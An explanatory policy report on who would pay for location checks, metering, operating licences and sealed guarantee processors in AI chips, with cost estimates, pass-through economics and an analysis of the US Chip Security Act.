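# Who Pays for Monitoring and Control Features in AI Chips

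## The features, the companies involved and how costs move between them

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, and data centres link thousands of them to train and run AI models. A governance feature is a function built into or attached to such a chip that lets an outside party verify the chip's location, measure what it computes or limit its use. Much of the literature uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for the same thing.

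Interest in these features comes largely from American export controls. The US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In 2024 neither its officials nor the exporters could reliably tell who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Other proposals are meant for possible treaties under which rival states would want proof about each other's AI projects without opening their own laboratories to inspection.

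The cost of monitoring and control features can fall on the company that designs the chip, the companies that buy or rent it, or taxpayers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticizes policy papers for invoking on-chip meters and kill switches without addressing whether anyone can build them or how much they would cost.

### The main features

Location verification usually works by timing a chip's replies. A landmark server, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that its owner cannot read, and the server measures the round-trip time. Half that time multiplied by the signal's speed gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip over fibre puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, and replies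 to several servers narrow the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than is physically possible, so a slow reply proves little about where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip cannot reply.

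A timed reply is worth nothing unless the server knows which chip sent it. Attestation of identity supplies that knowledge. The chip produces a signed report that ties the software it is running to a key anchored in the hardware, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the three standard roles: the attester (here the chip), the verifier who checks the report, and the relying party who acts on the result. A regulator could rely on reports that the manufacturer verifies, in which case the manufacturer runs the servers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has most of the machinery. The manufacturer fuses keys into it, and at start-up the chip checks that its firmware, the low-level code that controls it, carries the right signature. (Companies also sign attestations about their own inventories, but there the signature is a person's and the chip plays no part.)

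Metering means counting what a chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that counts clock cycles or something similar and signs the totals, so that an outsider can confirm they came from that device. The obvious use is checking compliance with laws that set computation thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators depend on the developers' own figures. The H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

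An operating licence lets a chip run at full performance until the licence runs out. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, so it can reject forgeries. A licence number that rises with each issue stops the owner from reusing an old licence, and a device number stops one licence from unlocking many chips. Once the chip has done the licensed amount of work, it slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of processors they already own, is a commercial precedent. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to chips with a few common security functions. An attacker with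 physical access could still defeat it.

The most ambitious proposal adds a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a "guarantee processor" that can inspect the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world. This processor could certify that a model took less than a stated amount of computation without revealing anything else about the model, or it could block work that breaks a rule. It would block the chip altogether if the owner failed to install a firmware update at a set interval, such as every three months. Opening the case would wipe the secret keys and, if the designers choose, blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

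Such a processor can be designed into the chip or added later. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne guess that building it into all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take roughly another three or four to drop out of frontier AI work. A retrofit, such as a replacement network card, would arrive sooner and might not need the chip designer's help, but an attacker could detach it more easily. It would also shift much of the work, and the initial cost, from the chip designer to whoever installs the part.

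### One chip from designer to developer

Nvidia designs chips that cloud providers rent out. It also writes the firmware and designs whole systems, such as its liquid-cooled Blackwell system, which connects 72 AI chips. Most governance features start with the designer because only the designer can change the chip or sign its firmware. Avellar and Grunewald would have designers write the location-checking code, give each chip its key and also set up the landmark servers.

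A foundry then manufactures the chip. Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the dominant makers of advanced logic chips. With so few makers, a register of every chip from the time it is manufactured is at least conceivable. The foundry could add the extra circuits and record each chip's identity. It could also report on its customers, as some foundries already must. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires chip fabricators to report quarterly on certain design firms they serve.

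Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo mount the chips in machines, and could also fit add-on hardware, keep serial-number records and vet buyers. Some machines go straight to the final customer and others pass through distributors and a loose network of smaller resellers, so the company that pays Nvidia is often not the one that uses the chips. Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them.

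The cloud provider buys the servers and rents them out, usually by the hour. Providers that specialise in AI chips are called "neoclouds". The provider keeps physical possession of the chips, so anyone who wants to see, touch or switch off a chip needs its cooperation. It could keep the connection to the landmark servers open and admit inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, which would give the owner a day or two to ship a specified chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Reporting would demand less of providers, since they already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. They can also already cut off a customer.

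The last company involved is the AI developer that rents the chip. It might have to supply records of its training runs or obtain licences for large ones, and any slowdown would affect its work. Some developers own their chips, so they also fill the cloud provider's role.

### Five kinds of cost

A one-off cost is money spent once on a design, however many chips the designer sells. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to secure the necessary features against tampering. A $50 million design effort, for example, would add $50 to each chip if the designer sold a million of them and $5,000 if it sold ten thousand, so the same mandate would raise a small designer's cost per chip far more than Nvidia's.

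Unit cost is the extra cost of each chip that carries the feature, such as the cost of silicon area, an added module, a case or more testing. Firmware adds almost no unit cost. Licence-checking circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, even if they were scattered across the whole chip, according to figures Ansari reports. A tamper-resistant case, by contrast, is a separate physical product that must also let a great deal of heat escape.

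Running costs recur every year once the chips are in use. They pay for landmark servers, licence servers, compliance staff and auditors.

Lost performance is also a running cost, but it should be listed separately because nobody is billed for it. A guarantee processor that inspects all traffic may slow the chip, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not yet addressed by how much. A sealed case can keep technicians from replacing a faulty part. O'Gara and colleagues reasonably worry about false alarms, each of which could interrupt a training run. If each chip raised one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would still have about two a week. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the industry would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with high-level backing.

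Government oversight is the fifth cost, and proposals that rely on private companies can easily understate it. BIS would still have to keep registers, investigate anomalies and visit data centres. The return requests described above would require secure storage and trained staff at embassies. Inspection has also become harder. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that left dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors must test whether the equipment works, which takes longer than reading labels. They also judge that BIS's resources would fall short even if Congress granted the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027. Accredited private auditors could do some of this work, but no accreditation system exists, and somebody would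 have to pay the auditors.

### Who is billed and who pays

The legal payer, the party that a law or contract requires to pay, may differ from the final payer, the party that bears the cost after prices have adjusted. If a law requires chip designers to pay for a feature and they raise their prices in response, cloud providers pay part of the cost. If cloud providers then raise their rental prices, AI developers pay part of that. A seller's pass-through is the share of a cost increase that it recovers through a higher price.

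In a competitive market, pass-through depends on elasticities, that is, on the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose a rule adds a small cost to every unit and sellers pass on a share x of it. Buyers face a price increase of x and cut their purchases in proportion to x times the absolute demand elasticity. Sellers absorb the remaining 1 − x and cut their output in proportion to (1 − x) times the supply elasticity. The market balances when the two cuts are equal, which gives

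pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of −1, buyers pay three quarters of the cost. If supply elasticity were 1 and demand elasticity −3, they would pay a quarter. The side less able to change how much it buys or sells when the price changes bears more of the cost, regardless of which side the law requires to pay.

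A dominant chip designer sets its own price, so the share of a cost increase it passes on depends on the shape of demand. If demand is a straight line, with price equal to a − b × quantity, and each chip costs a constant amount c to make, profit is highest at a price of (a + c)/2. A $100 rise in c then raises the most profitable price by $50, so a monopolist passes on exactly half of the increase. If demand instead has a constant elasticity, written as a positive number e greater than 1, the most profitable price is c × e/(e − 1), and the monopolist passes on more than the full increase. With e equal to 3, a $100 rise in c raises the price by $150.

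The last case, constant-elasticity demand, may not fit AI chips. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 71.1 per cent for fiscal 2026 and 75.0 per cent for the final quarter. If the 75 per cent is the margin on each additional chip, the price is four times the cost, and constant-elasticity demand would turn a $100 part into a $400 price rise. That result is a better reason to doubt the assumption than to expect such a rise. In theory, how much of the cost reaches buyers depends on the shape of demand for AI chips, which outsiders do not know.

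Limited output also affects who bears the cost. For example, a designer might be able to obtain only a million chips this year, each costing $8,000 to make, and already charge $30,000, the highest price at which all million will sell. If a new feature adds $100 to the cost of each chip and the designer raises its price to $30,100, some chips will go unsold, and each unsold chip forgoes about $22,000 of profit. The designer therefore keeps its price at $30,000 and absorbs the whole $100. (The competitive formula gives the same result: with fixed output the supply elasticity is zero, and so is pass-through.) If the designer instead charges $25,000 and keeps a waiting list, perhaps to look after long-standing customers, it can raise the price to $25,100 and still sell every chip, with only a slightly shorter waiting list. Whether a designer with limited output can pass on the cost thus depends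 on whether it already charges the highest price at which all its chips will sell. Nvidia's high gross margin doesn't show whether it does. The margin shows that Nvidia could absorb a small cost, but not that it would.

These results apply to costs that rise with the number of chips sold. A one-off design cost does not change the most profitable price, so at first it reduces the designer's profit. It reaches buyers later, if at all, by discouraging designers from releasing a chip or entering the market. Cloud providers cannot change the size of their fleets within a month, so a cost is hard to pass on at first. Over several years they can buy fewer chips, which raises rental prices.

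### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and leave out interest. They assume that a feature adds $100 to the cost of a chip, that the designer passes on half of that, and that the server maker and the cloud provider each pass on the full increase they face.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Unit cost of the feature (illustrative) | $100 |
| Share the designer passes on (illustrative) | one half |
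| Added cost to the cloud provider | $50 |
| Hours in a four-year life (illustrative) | 35,040 |
| Hours rented out, at 70 per cent (illustrative) | 24,528 |
| Added cost per rented hour | 0.2 cents |
| Share of a $3 hourly rent (illustrative) | 0.07 per cent |

A developer that rents 10,000 of these chips for 90 days would pay about $44,000 more on a bill of roughly $65 million, an increase it would hardly notice. The designer absorbs $50 a chip, or $50 million across a million chips, so it has a clear reason to object.

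On the same assumptions, a feature that slowed the chip by 1 per cent would reduce the work delivered in each $3 hour by 3 cents' worth, about fifteen times the added rent. Over the chip's life, the lost performance would total about $736, compared with $100 for the hardware. A cheap part that slows the chip slightly can therefore be the more expensive choice, and the developer bears the loss unless the rent falls to match.

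### Principles for choosing a payer

Lawmakers can directly choose only who is legally required to pay, and they need a reason for that choice. One principle, "the polluter pays" from environmental law, puts the cost on whoever causes the risk. In chip exports, that is the smuggler or a reseller who ignores the smuggling. The objection is that neither will be around to pay, so the charge will fall on honest companies that the government can reach.

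Another principle is that those who benefit should pay. If the benefit is national security, taxpayers should pay. The principle can also apply to chip designers, because a feature that satisfies regulators may open markets. Petrie suggests that firmware licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise bar. The principle is hard to apply because security benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute, and nobody can measure each party's share of the benefit.

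Economists often favour charging the party that can reduce a cost most cheaply. For a firmware feature, that party is almost certainly the chip designer, which can write the code once for every chip and has the skill to limit lost performance. But only the designer knows what the feature really costs, and a company that expects to pay for a mandate has a strong incentive to overstate the figure while lawmakers are still deciding.

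## What three kinds of feature would cost

The available cost estimates come from researchers outside the chip companies. Several of these researchers want the features adopted, so they may underestimate costs that a chip designer would overestimate. The estimates are most detailed for location checks that need only new firmware, and less detailed for designs that need new hardware.

### Location checks by firmware

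*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a location verification system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later writers cite this figure, which assumes that designers could use security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so the feature would probably need no new hardware. It also assumes that at most several dozen landmark servers would cover the world.

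The only calculation behind the figure is in a footnote, which describes its numbers as extremely tentative. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. At those prices, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. The higher total leaves $190,000 for everything else, including the engineers who write the firmware and the staff who investigate suspicious readings.

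A later IAPS estimate is much higher. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that IAPS expects the system to need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The article treats the earlier figure of under $1 million as the cost of the firmware update alone. Avellar and Grunewald use the same two figures and credit both to the 2024 paper. But that paper contains no estimate of a network costing millions a year, and its figure of under $1 million covered the servers as well as the firmware. Ansari, also writing in 2026, still reports that figure as covering both.

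The later figure therefore describes a bigger network of more expensive servers. Increasing the number of servers from 36 to 300, the middle of the later range, multiplies the yearly cost by about eight. Increasing the cost per server from $4,250, the middle of the 2024 range, to $25,000 multiplies it by about six. Together, the two changes raise the total from roughly $150,000 a year to $7.5 million. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald break down the $25,000, which might include staff, physical security or better connections.

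The larger number of servers is easier to explain, because it depends on what the regulator wants to know. IAPS gives the example of a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it, so a chip there must be within 933 kilometres and is almost certainly not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away and might be in China. One server is enough for Tokyo because the regulator only needs to know whether the chip might be in a restricted country. By the same reasoning, a few servers would be enough for each continent or region far from restricted countries, but major cities close to them would each need their own.

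Finding out where a chip is takes many more servers. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites academic tests that located machines to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts the number needed for good accuracy worldwide at fewer than 500, close to the top of the later IAPS range.

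Defending against determined smugglers would also raise the cost. Signals travel faster over a private fibre line than over the ordinary internet, where detours and congestion slow them down, so a smuggler who leases a line can make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The obvious defence is to put landmarks in several parts of each city of interest, which IAPS acknowledges would raise the cost significantly.

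A regulator could instead calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no private line can beat, but honest owners' chips would then often seem too far away. After a moderate amount of testing with real network timings, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Somebody would have to follow up those failures, and neither IAPS estimate includes the cost of that work.

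Renting servers could lower the cost. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google cloud servers, according to Transformer. This suggests that a network would not need its own machines everywhere.

The firmware itself is a one-off cost. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Critics of a short deadline argue that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, but Petrie answers that Nvidia's documents show the necessary secret key is already in the chip. One IAPS estimate puts the time needed at as little as six months.

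Chip owners would also have to reconfigure their networks, because firewalls normally block the messages that landmarks send. An ordinary processor in the server would have to relay the AI chip's signed replies. Each landmark might take 20 timings in a session and keep the fastest. That should have almost no effect on performance, though none of these sources reports a measurement.

The best guide to the government's share is the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill would make exporters adopt security mechanisms for advanced AI chips, possibly including location trackers. The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. That comes to $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new staff would finalize regulations, process licence applications,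 identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no money for landmark servers.

### Circuits built into the chip

Firmware can use only the hardware a chip already has. A designer will probably have to add circuits to make a chip meter its own work, or stop when its licence runs out, in a way that resists tampering by an owner with laboratory tools.

Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic the chip needs to work. Each block checks the operating licence independently and, as Ansari explains, uses a random number from tiny oscillators to reject old licences. When the licensed work runs out, the block halts its logic and the chip stops working properly. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but each is physically exposed, with no protective case.

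Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The estimate covers only transistors, so converting that share into dollars takes some assumptions. AI hardware can cost more than $25,000 per GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells), according to Fortune (2026). If Nvidia receives the full $25,000 and earns the 75 per cent gross margin it reported for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, the chip costs $6,250 to make. If all of that cost rose in proportion to the number of transistors, the blocks would add about $31. The real figure could well be lower, since part of the $6,250 pays for memory and packaging that the blocks would not change. But testing 10,000 extra blocks on every chip would add to the cost, and no engineering estimate of that seems to have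 been published.

The one-off cost is harder to estimate. Aarne and two co-authors, writing for CNAS, expect development to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips to take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A regulator would wait five and a half to eight years for broad coverage, and in the later years it would be paying to run a system that many chips in use could not join.

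Those development times come with no dollar figures. As an illustration, 100 engineers at $300,000 each a year would cost $45 million over 18 months and $120 million over four years. The team size is a guess, and a designer that added the feature to a chip it was already developing might spend much less. The development times are also untested. Ansari cites a review by Barnett and colleagues that rates on-chip mechanisms at low technological readiness because no working prototype exists.

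Ansari thinks the cheapest option is to adapt the counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips, adding logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. He would use this for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate and it matters less that the counters are vulnerable to cheating. He would reserve stronger hardware for international agreements.

Operating licences also bring running costs, because somebody has to issue them on time. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If an issuer's error left 10,000 chips without valid licences for a day, and the chips rented for $3 an hour, the lost work would be worth about $713,000. Owners would reasonably want long licences and a backup issuer, but long licences would give smugglers more time.

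### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

The guarantee processor and its sealed case are together called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. One strong case is easier to defend than thousands of exposed blocks, but it also creates a single point of failure.

Its designers, Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues, have said more about time than about money. They are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. They recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra so that the public can check its logic. Reusing existing designs should also save some engineering work.

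Nobody seems to have published an engineering estimate of the price of the processor, the case or the cooling, or of the lost performance. Petrie and Aarne's guesses about what the industry would tolerate can at least serve as a budget. For a $25,000 chip, they come to $250 to $500 in ordinary circumstances, $1,250 to satisfy a regulation, and $5,000 with high-level backing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a retrofitted version would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne's guesses for a built-in version imply a total of four to eight years. However, the shorter estimate is for hardware that only verifies location. A processor that inspected all traffic at full speed would probably take longer to develop.

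A designer can try to recover the cost of a feature in the price of a new chip. The owner of an existing chip has already paid for it, so the money for a retrofit must come from a separate charge, the owner's budget or a government. Installation also takes chips out of service. At a rent of $3 an hour and 70 per cent occupancy, one day offline loses the owner about $50 per chip, or $50 million across a million chips.

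Repairs could cost more than installation, depending on what goes inside the case. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. If each case held a server with eight such chips and failures were independent, about 3.5 per cent of cases would contain a failed chip each year. Opening a case for repair would wipe its secret keys. If the owner then had to discard the whole server, seven working chips would be lost with each failed one, at an average cost of about $775 per chip per year. Putting each chip in its own case would avoid that loss. A trusted technician who could reseal the case and install new keys would also avoid it, but someone would have to pay the technician.

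### The cost per chip

The table below applies the same calculation to all three designs. The sales figures, one million chips for a dominant designer and 10,000 for a small one, are illustrative. The server costs use the top of IAPS's later range and assume that each designer runs its own landmark network for four years.

| Cost | Location firmware | Built-in circuits | Guarantee processor and case |
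|---|---|---|---|
| Total one-off cost | $1 million (published upper limit) | $50 million (assumed) | $100 million (assumed) |
| One-off cost per chip, 1,000,000 sold | $1 | $50 | $100 |
| One-off cost per chip, 10,000 sold | $100 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Unit cost | $0 (assumed) | $31 (from the transistor count) | $500 (assumed) |
| Servers per chip, 1,000,000 sold | $50 | no published estimate | no published estimate |
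| Servers per chip, 10,000 sold | $5,000 | no published estimate | no published estimate |
| Value of 1 per cent lost performance | $736 | $736 | $736 |

The last row uses a rent of $3 an hour and 70 per cent occupancy over four years. A buyer could also make up for a 1 per cent slowdown by buying 1 per cent more chips. That would cost $250 per original chip, plus the extra power and space, so $736 may be somewhat high.

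For the dominant designer's chips, a 1 per cent slowdown would cost more than everything else combined. Before any slowdown, location firmware would cost $51 a chip, built-in circuits $81 and the guarantee processor $600. A slowdown of just 0.11 per cent would match the cost of the built-in circuits, and one of 0.8 per cent would match the cost of the guarantee processor. If a 1 per cent slowdown is instead given the lower value of $250, it would still cost more than the built-in circuits but less than the guarantee processor. Location firmware should avoid almost all of this cost because answering a landmark takes so little work.

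For the small designer, one-off costs account for most of the cost of both hardware designs, which is $5,031 a chip for the built-in circuits and $10,500 a chip for the guarantee processor. Lost performance, valued at $736 a chip, exceeds the one-off costs only once sales pass about 68,000 chips for the built-in circuits and about 136,000 for the guarantee processor.

The small designer could avoid paying $5,000 a chip for landmark servers. A landmark can time any company's chips if it can check their signatures, so designers could share one network, and the small designer's share would fall to around $50 a chip. Sharing a hardware design is harder because each company would have to fit the circuits into its own chip. A mandate for built-in hardware would therefore favour the largest designers unless somebody paid for a common design. The dominant designer's server cost could also fall to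 $12.50 a chip if it sold a million chips every year and each lasted four years, because the network would then serve four million chips at once.

### What Nvidia could absorb or pass on

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes Nvidia as the largest seller of AI chips, so the high-volume figures are the relevant ones. For a $25,000 chip, location firmware would cost 0.2 per cent of the price, built-in circuits 0.3 per cent and a guarantee processor 2.4 per cent. A 1 per cent slowdown would raise the cost of the guarantee processor to 5.3 per cent, slightly more than Petrie and Aarne think the industry would accept to satisfy a regulation. For the small designer, the hardware for built-in circuits would cost 20 per cent of the same price, and the hardware for a guarantee processor 42 per cent.

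Nvidia could absorb the cost of any of the three kinds of feature. If it kept the price at $25,000, an added cost of $31 per unit would lower a 75 per cent gross margin to 74.9 per cent, and $500 would lower it to 73 per cent. Gross margin excludes design work, which counts as research and development spending. These percentages slightly understate the effect, because the $25,000 is Fortune's figure for what a buyer pays, and Nvidia may not receive all of it.

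Whether Nvidia could pass the cost on during a shortage depends on whether buyers are already queueing at its current price. Fortune reports that smaller companies could struggle to get chips during supply shortages in 2025. If those companies were willing to pay Nvidia's price and still could not get chips, Nvidia could probably have added even $600 without losing a sale. But small companies often buy through resellers. If resellers had already raised their prices to match the shortage, an increase from Nvidia would probably have reduced their markup and left the final price about the same.

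Scarcity also raises the cost of built-in circuits above what they cost to manufacture. If 0.5 per cent more transistors take up 0.5 per cent more area, the foundry gets about 0.5 per cent fewer chips from the same amount of silicon. When the foundry has no spare capacity, each missing chip costs Nvidia $18,750 in gross profit on the assumptions above. Spread over the chips it does sell, that is about $94 each, three times the $31 manufacturing cost. Buyers would bear part of this cost, because a smaller supply lets Nvidia charge more. If the shortage is in memory or packaging instead, Nvidia would lose few or no sales because of the extra silicon area.

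## The Chip Security Act: a duty on exporters with no money attached

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have reached a barred destination such as China. Firmware location checks, the cheapest feature priced above, could meet this requirement, as could inspections or signed company inventories. The bill offers no grant, tax credit or reimbursement to the companies that would do the work.

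### Where the bill stands

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the bill in the House of Representatives with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Three months later, he proposed new wording in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added the Act to a larger bill.

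By November the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a single text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording that month and that the leaders of both parties in the House backed chip restrictions in the final bill. It attributes part of the momentum to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

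On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence bill, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg. The report's unnamed sources described the changes to the Act as minimal and expected the full text within days. Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December 2026, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Even minimal changes could affect who pays, because that depends heavily on short exemptions and on whether a clause uses "shall" or "may".

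### Who would have to comply

Huizenga's June text would give Commerce a year from enactment to require that every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, be "secured by a chip security mechanism". That phrase doesn't specify which company must secure the chip. Huizenga's announcement and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal from a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, both state that "advanced chip manufacturers" would have to implement the measures. The Congressional Budget Office instead describes a requirement on exporters.

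The budget office's description is closer to the bill's text. A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes BIS's export controls, and those controls apply to whoever ships or transfers the chip, even if another company designed it. If Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which ships finished servers to a cloud provider in Malaysia, the server maker would be responsible for the second shipment. If the cloud provider later sold its used chips to a neighbour, it would be responsible for that transfer.

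Neither company could write the firmware, because only Nvidia can sign code for its chips. If Commerce chose firmware checks, Nvidia would do much of the work whichever company the rule addressed, and its contracts would determine whether it charged for that work. Congress would also leave the choice of legal payer partly to a Commerce regulation. The June text requires the department to seek public comment on guidance "to clarify the categories of persons subject to this requirement".

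Foundries are the clearest exception. TSMC would not have to secure the chips it makes from Nvidia's designs, though a company that both designed and fabricated a chip would have to secure it. The exemption is practical, since a foundry cannot add firmware to another company's design. However, Commerce could keep a register of exported chips and require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding them to supply information for it, and that requirement seems to cover foundries.

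The register is optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants Commerce to be required to keep one, because the records could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, quotes several clauses of the March committee version, two of which differ from the June text in ways that affect cost.

Under the March text, Commerce had to require mechanisms that could detect illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, it had to do so only as far as its own report to Congress recommended, and those recommendations were supposed to be cost-effective. The June wording would therefore give an exporter a much better argument against an expensive requirement.

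The other difference is in the duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The March version called for a final rule that "includes" this duty, while the June version calls for one that "may include" it. Such reports could become a large running cost. If 1 per cent of 250,000 exported chips failed a check each month, and each failure took an hour to investigate, exporters would need about 16 full-time staff. These figures are illustrative, but a strict location system could easily fail more than 1 per cent of chips that are where they should be.

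### Which company would do the work

Both versions let Commerce choose among audits, company attestations and timed location checks. The June text also allows any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a barred destination. Neither version specifies who pays for each method, so the table below infers who would do the work.

| Mechanism | Who would do most of the work | What others would have to do |
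|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | A private auditor or BIS inspectors | The cloud provider admits them and opens its records |
| Company attestations | The cloud provider that controls the chips | Commerce decides which companies to trust |
| Timed location checks | The chip designer | The cloud provider lets the messages through its firewall |

An audit costs roughly the same whether a data centre holds a thousand chips or fifty thousand, so small operators would pay far more per chip. Suppose a private auditor charges $50,000 a visit and comes twice a year for four years. The total is $400,000, or $400 a chip for a site with 1,000 chips and $8 a chip for a site with 50,000. The exporter might hire the auditor at first, but it could make the visits a condition of sale and bill the customer.

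The bill calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman also wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment. Surprise visits would probably cost more, because auditors would have to travel at short notice and could not combine nearby sites into one trip.

Attestations would suit large American cloud companies. The June text would let a company based in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically sign a statement that all its chips are accounted for. The company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, operates them itself and controls their disposal. The certificate would cover repairs only where the company carried them out or directly supervised them. A company that already tracks its equipment this closely would mostly pay for compliance staff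 and legal review.

A foreign cloud provider could sign such a statement only if Commerce judged it reliable. The conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign provider would have to certify. If Commerce accepted few foreign companies, a neocloud in Malaysia might have to pay for audits while the local subsidiary of an American rival only had to sign a statement.

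Timed location checks would move most of the work back to the chip designer, which would write the code and probably run the landmark servers. IAPS's estimates of the cost range from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone.

The June text would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company according to the risk of diversion. That could save money where the risk is low, but it would also concentrate the cost on customers, including honest ones, in places that smugglers use. Nvidia could reduce the burden on those customers by charging everyone the same price and paying for the extra checks itself, but buyers elsewhere might then bear part of the cost.

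### What the bill would not require

Huizenga's June text limits the cost by listing features that it does not direct Commerce to require. These include any location check that "requires physical changes to hardware" and any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Operating licences that slow or stop a chip also appear to be covered. The Act would therefore not require most of the expensive features described earlier.

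These limits are weaker than prohibitions. The list begins with "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". Read literally, that means only that the Act does not order Commerce to require new hardware for location checks. The same list leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. A chip designer that wanted lasting protection from a hardware mandate would need a clause barring Commerce from imposing one.

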